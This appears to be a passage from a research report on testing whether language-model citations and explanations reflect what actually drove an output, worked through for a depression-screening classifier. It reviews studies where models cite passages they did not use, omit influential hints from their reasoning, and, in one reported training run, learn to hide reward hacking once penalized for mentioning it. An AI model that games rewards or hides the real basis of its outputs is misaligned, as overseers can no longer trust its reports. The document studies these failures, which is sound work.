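Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful when the system retrieved the cited document, and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They add that, for any faithful citation, changing the relevant information in the cited document should lead the model to make a different statement or reach the same one another way, such as from a different document or its memory. Adding irrelevant documents should leave the citation in place, as long as the answer stays the same.

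The conditions apply to one statement at a time, and a classifier's output contains several. The sentence that quotes the line on fatigue may well depend on the retrieved passage, but the label is a separate statement that the passage may not affect. For a classifier, the passage's causal effect on the label matters most.

### Planting words in other passages

Most of the evidence comes from question answering. Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant documents on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for cited answers. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and marked which words came from which passage. The researchers then copied one of the marked phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked the same question again.

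Wallat and colleagues added a bare phrase to a passage, which gave the model no good reason to cite it. Command R+ still cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The researchers conclude that post-rationalization is common, but acknowledge that they tested only one model.

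The 57% figure is the rate at which one 2024 model responded to the most effective of three traps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) overgeneralizes it by presenting it as a share of citations "in current attributed RAG systems".

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their version has three steps:

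1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The passage it did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers again. The program finds the sentence closest to the original one and records which passage it cites.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

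Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it, and subtracted that rate:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

The table compares the two studies on Natural Questions, a set of questions that both used.

| Passage that received the words | Command R+ | Qwen, words planted | Qwen, no words planted | Effect in points |
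|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting citations in the matching sentence | 55% | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | not reported | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the original answer already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate with nothing planted is 100% and planting could only lower it. Without that control, the 84.1% would look like widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations in the matching sentence removes this problem, although the resulting 13.0% is based on just 69 sentences. Wallat and colleagues also describe looking at citations for the planted statement, so their 55% may not have the same error, but they had no control to rule it out.

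The missing control can't explain the gap between 57% and 14%. If the original input included a passage that the model didn't cite, removing the planted words restores that input, and the model repeats its original answer. The gap must come from other differences between the studies. Command R+ predicts which documents to cite before it writes anything and attaches citations to short phrases, whereas Qwen had to attach one to each full sentence.

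The studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues found the old statement in the new answer only 63% to 70% of the time, and the 12% is a share of those cases (116 of 936). The same 116 citations would be 9% of all 1,344 questions in that condition. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case and found that the chosen four words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, because the model tends to repeat itself.

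The effect for retrieved but uncited passages was 9.1 to 14.8 points on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 2.9 points on one based on web pages. The effect therefore depends on the material as well as the model, and none of these figures is a good estimate for a system that cites diagnostic criteria.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully. Their rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, and the only statistically significant change was for the worse. The study could reliably detect only shifts of about seven points, around half the original rate or more, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the reward never depended on the citations, so there was little reason to expect them to improve. There is likewise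 little reason to expect citations to improve in a psychological classifier that developers train only to match questionnaire scores.

### What a moved citation shows

The citation was wrong after it moved from the Ledger article to the cartoon, but this doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have taken its answer from the Ledger article in both runs and then chosen which source to cite by matching words. If so, only the second citation was unfaithful.

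Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document affected the statement. A document can affect the statement even if the model would have cited something else under other circumstances. To conclude that a moved citation is unfaithful, they therefore need their extra condition about irrelevant documents. They acknowledge that the test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

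Khan and Bhuyan also object that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies. The objection seems weak in the Joker case, where the planted fragment doesn't name the role.

A citation that does not change when a passage is planted is just as ambiguous. A model that answers from memory and then searches for similar wording will usually cite the passage that states the fact, which a faithful model would also cite. Planting tests therefore measure how strongly surface wording attracts a citation. They give us a good reason not to treat citations as a record of where an answer came from, but they do not estimate how often a model did not use the source it cited.

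### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test is to change what the passages state and ask the question again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, changing it throughout the passages. For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the edited passages gave the date as 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. The passages no longer contained 1037, so the model must have produced it from memory. But when edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated 1967.

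Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers kept the original number. Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with size. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers that followed the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about whether the answer came from memory or from the passages.

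The rates depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passage. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the original year. Editing the titles too, and dropping questions that contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. This model's rate was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how implausible the new date is, and rejecting an absurd date is reasonable. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful response, repeating the edited date and adding that the source seemed to be wrong.

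Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify which answers came from memory, and found that they did no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory picking a passage that agrees with its answer, so that the citation passes a check for support. The argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result, because the edited passages in their test contradicted the answers and a competent checker should have detected that. The entailment models probably failed because they were small.

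A model that has memorized a fact may still follow a passage that contradicts it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. It kept its own number for 13.2% of the claims it could answer unaided and 2.9% of those it could not.

### How a model decides to cite

These tests all rely on the output to infer the process. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model each question twice, once with a one-sentence document containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it. After giving its answer, the model normally opened a citation bracket if the document contained the answer and ended the sentence with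 a period if it didn't.

The researchers then used activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Patching means copying some activations from one run into the other and observing whether the output changes. Van Dort and Heuss measured how much more strongly the model favored a bracket over a period, and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs a patch restored:

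$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here *D* is the preference for the bracket. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

Many parts of the model contribute to the decision to cite. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries information from there to the word "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. In the middle layers, disrupting a single component could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring one typically brought back only 10% to 30%, so the decision seems to need several conditions at once.

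The activations at the answer ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences on the model's decision to cite the document, as they should have been if the model cited it because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow matching of names and may run in parallel to the process that produces the answer.

The evidence for matching is good. The researchers recovered more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components they had identified, with little effect on the answers. They also removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations by weakening components. The evidence for a separate process is weaker, because they didn't trace how the model produced its answers and so can't tell how far the two processes overlap.

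The documents also favored matching by name, because the irrelevant sentences were about other subjects and checking for "Uganda" was enough to decide correctly. A sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test of whether the model needs more than a shared name. The equivalent for a classifier would be an explanation that cites an entry headed "Fatigue" because the explanation contains the word "fatigue", whether or not the entry influenced the label. Nobody seems to have tested this. The study also covers only one small model and very short documents.

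### Scoring the effect of each passage

Context attribution methods estimate how much each passage affects an output. A simple one, leave-one-out, removes a single passage and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. For a classifier, the score of passage *i* would be:

$$s_i=\log p(y\mid C,x)-\log p(y\mid C\setminus c_i,x)$$

Here *y* is the label, *x* is the transcript, *C* is the full set of passages and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the one removed. Suppose the model gives "likely depressed" a probability of 0.80 with every passage present. If removing the entry on fatigue lowers this to 0.60, the entry's score is log 0.80 − log 0.60 = 0.29. If removing the entry on appetite lowers it only to 0.79, that entry's score is 0.01.

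Leave-one-out scoring takes one extra run per passage, which adds up over many people and long lists of passages. AttriBoT approximates the scores with less compute, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for ways to estimate all of them with fewer runs. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results. Removing combinations helps when two passages contain the same rule. Removing only one of them may change nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out would give both a score near zero.

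A low score has a second possible cause, which recombining cannot fix. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model has already memorized its content. They trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with three passages from that collection and three from a collection the models had never processed. They adapted four attribution methods to tell the two sources apart. The methods were right about half the time, about as often as guessing would be, and the best result was 52%. After training, the methods also ranked the same passages quite differently.

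This is a serious problem for diagnostic criteria, since the earlier results on *MENTALBENCH* suggest that models have largely memorized them. If the DSM-5 entry on fatigue scores 0.01, the classifier may have ignored the definition of fatigue or applied it from memory. Deleting text can't distinguish these cases, because it leaves the memorized copy in place.

### A test for classifiers

Combining deletion with an edit gives a better test. Take a classifier that retrieves the DSM-5 rule that symptoms of a major depressive episode must last at least two weeks. A tester runs it on the same interviews several times and changes only this rule. Here are invented results for 200 people:

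| What the model receives as the duration rule | Labels that differ from the original run |
|---|---|
| The original text again | 2 |
| "14 days" instead of "two weeks" | 14 |
| Nothing | 16 |
| An equally long passage about dental care | 18 |
| "Six months" instead of "two weeks" | 44 |

Rerunning the original text measures random variation. The "14 days" version measures how many labels change when the passage is reworded but the rule stays the same. Subtracting its 14 label changes, as Khan and Bhuyan subtract their control, leaves 2 for deletion, 4 for the irrelevant passage and 30 (15% of the sample) for "six months". This pattern would suggest that the model has memorized the two-week rule but follows the passage when the two conflict.

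The controls matter because harmless changes can alter many labels. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four open models sort news events using a list of written definitions. Reversing only the order of the definitions altered 21.2% of the labels. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a comparison of overall accuracy alone would have missed these changes.

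*OAK-Mind* (2026) includes a deletion test of a system that infers changes in depression and anxiety from passive sensing data. Its developers compare the full system with a version that lacks the knowledge they took from the literature. That comparison can show whether the knowledge improves the system on average. To learn whether a cited passage affected one person's label, a tester has to compare labels person by person.

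Each person's history also determines whether their label should change under the "six months" rule. Suppose Omar, who has felt low every day since March, was interviewed in October. His symptoms have lasted about seven months, so his label should stay the same. Lena, another invented participant, has had all her symptoms for five weeks, so her label should change from "likely depressed" to "not depressed". If Omar's label changes too, the edit has had some effect unrelated to its meaning. The 30 extra changes would be strong evidence of reliance if 35 of the 200 people were in Lena's position, but much weaker evidence if 150 were.

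The tester should insert the passages directly instead of letting the system search again, because after a deletion the search would fetch the next passage on its list. The tester must also change every copy of the duration rule, including copies in headings and instructions, or the original will still reach the model, as it did through the titles that Abbas and colleagues overlooked.

A plain search-and-replace, though, would also change phrases that set how far back the model may look rather than how long symptoms must last. For example, the prompt in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) limits the model to evidence from the past two weeks. Changing that to six months would let in more evidence and could produce more positive labels, whereas a stricter duration rule should produce fewer.

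The test doesn't require knowing anyone's true diagnosis, because it compares the system's labels only with its earlier ones. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) also recommends label-free tests, so that researchers can find out early whether a model can work with their definitions. A label-first system needs no such test. In an evidence-only design, the tester can also see which items of extracted evidence changed.

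### When the label stays the same

Suppose the model still labels Lena "likely depressed" after the tester deletes the two-week duration rule. The model may have memorized the rule, another passage may imply it, or the label may never have depended on duration.

Running the model without any criteria helps narrow this down. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses such a "closed-book" condition for clinical guidelines, in which the model gets only the topic and must give the current recommendation. A tester could ask the classifier's model how long a major depressive episode must last. If it answers "two weeks", deleting the passage would not reveal much. That answer would show only that the model could have applied the rule to Lena without the passage.

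If her label also stays the same after the change to "six months", the passage probably had little influence on it. Several studies suggest this could happen often. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models labeled political texts using definitions that the researchers had attached to the wrong names. Similarly, if the entry headed "Depression" described anxiety, a model that follows the definitions should give an anxious person the label "depression".

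| Text to label (Mistral-7B) | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original meaning of the names |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Reports of political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% |

The rest of the labels matched neither scheme or were invalid. Fine-tuning two models on the researchers' labeled texts made them keep the original meanings even more often, by 5 to 29 points. Developers who fine-tune a classifier on labeled interviews may therefore make it more accurate but less responsive to the criteria it cites.

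He and colleagues also found that models rarely followed swapped definitions, but some of their prompts still contained the original names, so the models received contradictory instructions. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to this report's subject, in which models sort posts by the aspect of well-being they concern, such as social or physical. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.35 with the correct definitions and 0.17 on average with swapped ones, while Llama 3 fell only from 0.20 to 0.15. The definitions had some influence on the labels but didn't fully determine them.

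These results seem to conflict with those of Abbas and colleagues, whose models usually followed an edited date, but the tasks are different. A model can repeat a date by copying it, whereas following a swapped definition requires it to apply a rule to a new text and override the ordinary meaning of a familiar word. Changing "two weeks" to "six months" falls between the two, since the edit is a single number but the model must compare it with what the person said. The published results therefore don't predict how a given classifier would respond, and many of them come from small or older models.

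Keeping the label can also be the right response. DSM-5 requires two weeks, so a model that ignores "six months" prevents a corrupted entry from changing Lena's label. The citation is still misleading if the explanation presents that entry as the basis for her label. The most informative output would keep the label and state that the retrieved text conflicts with the usual criterion, much as the largest Qwen model did with some of its edited dates.

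### When the label follows the edit

If Lena's label changes to "not depressed" under the "six months" rule, and the control edits don't change it, the passage affected the label in that run. This is also decent evidence about the original run, where the passage and the model's memory agreed. Deleting the passage from that run might change nothing, because either one could have been enough to produce the label. Deletion tests whether the system needed the passage to label Lena. The edit tests whether the passage overrides the model's memory when the two differ, which is mainly what someone needs to know when updating the knowledge base to a new edition of the criteria.

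A system that follows a tester's false rule would presumably follow a typing error, an outdated entry or a malicious edit just as readily. Lena would then lose her label, and the explanation would quote the knowledge base correctly and report accurately how the label arose. It would meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions and still be wrong about the diagnostic criteria.

Systems that retrieve labeled posts as examples may be especially likely to cite a passage that didn't influence the label. Mishra and colleagues gave models definitions along with similar texts and their labels. When the definitions followed a new labeling scheme but the examples followed the old one, Mistral's F1 on the new scheme was about 0.02. When the researchers relabeled the examples to match the definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. On the two tasks where examples helped most, choosing the most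 common label among them, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

So the labels on retrieved posts can have a large effect where written definitions have little. The definitions are easier to check, but they may have less influence on the label. This also makes errors in the examples more worrying, such as the "Suicide Watch" label on a post by someone worried about a friend. However, Mishra and colleagues relabeled examples systematically, and they caution that their results don't show how much harm a single wrong label would do.

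Developers can reduce the risk from edits to the knowledge base while still letting the system use its sources. They can restrict who may make edits, record the edition and date of every entry, and rerun a fixed set of interviews after each change. If a correction to one entry on sleep changes 30 labels, someone should review the transcripts behind those labels before the new version goes into use.

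## Whether the symptoms named in the explanation drove the label

The classifier could have based its label on something other than Nora's four symptoms, such as the interviewer's questions, and then listed the symptoms because explanations of depression usually list symptoms.

Testing whether the named symptoms drove the label is harder than testing the influence of a retrieved passage, which is a separate block of text that a tester can delete or replace. A symptom may come up in several remarks, overlap with other symptoms, or be implied by something the person said.

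### Stated reasons that omit the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues later tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write long working notes before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

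Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these responses that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Because the range is so wide, developers can't assume that published results for other models apply to the one behind their classifier.

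How often models mentioned an influential hint also depended on its type. They mentioned only 53.9% of those that exploited their tendency to agree with the user. A referral note saying "her doctor suspects depression" could influence a classifier similarly. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is worrying for screening, where the unmentioned cue may well be one that usually points to the right label.

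Such cues seem less likely to appear in the printed explanation than in the working notes. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the notes, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap. Notes are usually longer than answers and so have more chances to contain a keyword, which may explain part of the difference. The rates also depend on how researchers count. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

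An explanation is also suspect if its reasons stay the same when the conclusion changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. On a measure of text similarity, these pairs scored 96% as high as pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. I would not put much weight on the 96%, because two texts about the same question will share most of their words anyway, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion. But if a classifier listed the same four symptoms for Nora under "likely depressed" and "not depressed", a reader would have good reason to doubt that the symptoms had determined the label.

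Training can make hidden influences more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that in effect penalized the model for openly discussing reward hacking in its written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

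This was one small run, and it did not involve psychological classifiers, but a classifier's developers could easily create the same pressure. For example, if they penalize explanations that mention a person's accent, the model may learn to leave accents out of its explanations while still using them to assign labels.

### Removing the concepts that a model cites

Hint experiments add a cause and look for it in the explanation. Ablation starts from the explanation and removes the causes it names. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and offered five possible answers. Six models answered the questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again. Their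 causal faithfulness score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

$$\text{CFS}(q,m)=\frac{\left|\{c\in C: A(q\setminus c)\neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

Here *q* is the question, *m* is the model, *C* is the set of concepts the model cited and *A* is its answer. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score was 0.60.

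Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Among the reported categories, this share was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomy, at 31.8%. The symptom figure is based on only 156 concepts, about 30 of which changed an answer. Scores were also lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398).

The 19.2% comes from exam vignettes rather than mental-health screening, so it does not estimate how often the symptoms in an explanation like Nora's affect the label. An exam writer chooses the details of a case to lead to one option, whereas a person in a screening interview talks about many things, and the label often depends on a total score.

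The numbers are hard to interpret even for exams. Bolla and colleagues don't describe a control in which they repeated the same question with nothing removed, so some answers may have changed by chance. Two of their other experiments give a rough idea of how many. In one, each model answered every question ten times, at a setting that allows some randomness. In the other, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail.

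| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by a paraphrase | Two ordinary runs that differ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

The last column follows from how often each model gave its most common answer. If that answer makes up 92% of runs, two runs picked at random will differ at least 8% of the time.

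Paraphrasing a case changed 22.5% of answers on average, almost as many as removing a cited concept (23.3%). Paraphrasing is an imperfect control because it rewrites the whole case and may lose a detail. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removal changed more than twice as many answers as paraphrasing did, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably affected their answers. For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, the changes after removal may reflect little more than unstable answers.

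It is also unclear what some of the removals took out. In the newborn's case, DiGeorge syndrome counted as a causal concept, but the model had inferred this diagnosis, and the printed version of the case does not mention it.

Scores were lower on correct answers, and Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can get the right answer through a shortcut and then add plausible clinical reasons. That may happen, but uncertainty is a simpler explanation, because an unsure model is more likely to be wrong and to change its answer after any edit. They also found that scores were higher on hard questions and lower where a model answered consistently (a correlation of −0.47), which fits this explanation.

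In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. A single model's lists also overlapped by only 3% to 13% from run to run, so the measure may be treating different wordings as different concepts. The low overlap between models therefore may not mean that they agreed for different reasons.

### Six symptoms and a rule that needs five

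Chance can make the score too high. Redundancy, where several symptoms support the same label, can make it far too low.

Suppose Lena, whose symptoms have lasted five weeks, reports six of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of a major depressive episode: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness and poor concentration. The rule requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. The classifier applies this rule exactly, and its explanation lists all six symptoms.

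If a tester removes fatigue, five symptoms remain, including both core ones, so the label stays. Removing low mood also leaves five, including loss of interest, the other core symptom. No single removal changes the label, so Lena's explanation scores 0 out of 6 even though the classifier counted every symptom the explanation named. Removing any of the 15 possible pairs leaves four symptoms, which is too few, so the label changes.

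If Lena had only five of these symptoms, removing any one would change the label, and the explanation would score 5 out of 5. Yet the classifier would have followed the same rule and described it just as accurately. The score mostly reflects how close a person's symptom count is to the threshold, so clear cases get the worst scores.

A bad explanation can also get a high score. If Nora's classifier adds up her item scores, removing any one of the four items puts her total below the cut-off, so her explanation would get a perfect score even though it includes the quotation about her sister.

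Bolla and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant cues and recommend removing several concepts at once. Recording a probability or total score also helps, because removing a concept can lower the probability without changing the label, as it did for Omar.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, offer a systematic way to combine many removals. Imagine adding Lena's symptoms to an empty transcript one at a time, in every possible order, and giving credit to whichever symptom changes the label to "likely depressed". The Shapley value of symptom *i* is its average credit:

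$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* symptoms, *S* is the set already added, and *v* is 1 if the label is "likely depressed" and 0 if not. For Lena, the label always changes when the fifth symptom is added. Each of her six symptoms comes fifth in one sixth of the orders, so each has a value of 1/6, compared with zero under single removal.

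This assumes that a tester can remove a symptom completely, which is easier in a table than in a transcript. Deleting "I'm exhausted all the time" would leave the mentions of Nora's four hours of sleep and her night shifts, and a model could infer tiredness from either.

### Attribution scores and written reasons

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible combinations. The scores come from changes in the model's output, so they don't depend on the model's stated reasons. However, computing them takes many model runs. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 runs to explain one loan application with 21 features, even with a version of SHAP chosen for its efficiency.

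In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared the sentences that SHAP scored as most important with those that language models picked. The task was to rate the quality of a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 using a classroom transcript, which resembles rating symptom severity from an interview. For each transcript, they deleted the ten highest-ranked sentences one after another and measured how the rating changed. Deleting the sentences with the highest SHAP scores typically changed the ratings more, and more consistently, than deleting those the language models had picked.

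The SHAP scores came from smaller models that the researchers had trained on the task, while the picks came from prompted language models, so the comparison involves different types of model as well as different types of explanation. The language models also ranked the sentences in response to a separate prompt, rather than giving them as reasons along with a rating.

AlMarri and colleagues asked four small models whether each feature in three financial datasets would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, then compared the replies with the models' SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. This is weak evidence about explanations of individual decisions, because the researchers asked about each feature in general, without showing the models a particular case. The models also performed poorly on the financial tasks.

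A high attribution score shows that the output depends on a piece of text, but not why. If "exhausted" raises Nora's score, the classifier may have detected fatigue, or it may have learned that the word is common in depression forum posts. Removing words can also produce sentences that nobody would say, and the model's output on them may not show how it handles ordinary speech.

Mental-health studies would be a better guide than studies of exams, classrooms or loans. But Kaliosis and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean whether an explanation is supported, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya use it to mean agreement with clinical reasoning, so neither study shows which symptoms affect the label.

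### Rewording, changing facts and probing

Paraphrasing tests whether a label depends on wording. If replacing "exhausted" with "worn out" changes Nora's label, the symptoms in her explanation can't be the whole cause, since they are the same in both versions. A stable label is less informative, because a classifier that relied on the topic of conversation instead of the symptoms could also give the same label after rewording.

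A counterfactual edit changes a fact and keeps the text natural. A tester could replace Nora's remark about choir with "I stopped going to choir, I just couldn't face it". If loss of pleasure counts towards her label as the explanation implies, her score for that item should rise or stay at the maximum. This can show that the classifier responds to the symptom in a sensible direction, which deletion alone can't do. But the edit may also change other things, since a person who can't face choir may sound sad as well as uninterested.

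Testers can also edit facts that should make no difference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one by an older kind of program. They kept the summaries the same but added correct labels, swapped labels or impressive but meaningless badges, which substantially influenced both the models' verdicts and the reasons they gave. Testers could similarly run a classifier on the same interview with and without a note that a psychiatrist had referred the person. If the note changes the score and the explanation cites only symptoms, the explanation has left out a cause.

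Tapwal and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by making the model write down its evidence first, locking that record, and then basing the scores on it alone. But the note about the psychiatrist could still influence which evidence the model writes down, as in the evidence-only designs described earlier.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a different approach and measure whether explanations help predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person whose record differed in one or two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible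 gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and *a* is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

Explanations helped with every model tested, with scores ranging from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. This is the best evidence here that stated reasons carry information about how a model behaves.

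Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also criticize tests that change only one concept at a time, because such tests miss how concepts work together, as Lena's symptoms do. They argue that tests based on tricking a model will become less useful as models get harder to trick. Their test used tables with a few clearly defined features, so it may not work as well on interviews, where it is much harder to find two people who differ in only one or two ways.

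All these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Probing instead trains a simple classifier to predict something from the model's internal activity, such as the answer it will eventually give. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that used probing to show that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning. If a probe could predict Nora's label before the model had written any reasons, that would suggest the reasons came too late to affect the label.

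However, an early prediction by a probe would not prove that the label was fixed before the model counted the symptoms. Someone with eight clear symptoms will probably get the label "likely depressed" whatever procedure the model uses, so a probe could predict the label early even if the model counted the symptoms properly afterwards. A probe shows that information is present in the model's activity. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activity and observe the output, as van Dort and Heuss did with citations.

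### The interviewer's questions as a shortcut

The clearest mental-health example of a hidden cause comes from DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews conducted by an animated character called Ellie. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of classifier, Longformer (a language model for long documents) and a graph model that learns which words go with depression. They trained one version of each on the participants' words alone and another on Ellie's words alone.

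Both models classified the 35 evaluation interviews better from Ellie's words than from the participants'. The graph model scored an F1 of 0.88 with her words and 0.85 with theirs, a difference of one person. Longformer scored 0.84 with her words (about five wrong labels) and 0.72 with theirs (about nine). A classifier could therefore identify most of the depressed participants without receiving any of their words.

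This is possible because Ellie's questions depend on the answers she gets. Her operator could choose from 191 set phrases. If a participant said yes to "have you been diagnosed with depression", Ellie would then ask questions like "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". These follow-up questions reveal the participant's answer. In an interview that Burdisso and colleagues print, the graph model did not use the question about diagnosis, which Ellie might ask anyone, and relied on four other questions from that part of the interview. Longformer scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's questions, where most of the follow-up questions occur, and 0.60 with only the first half.

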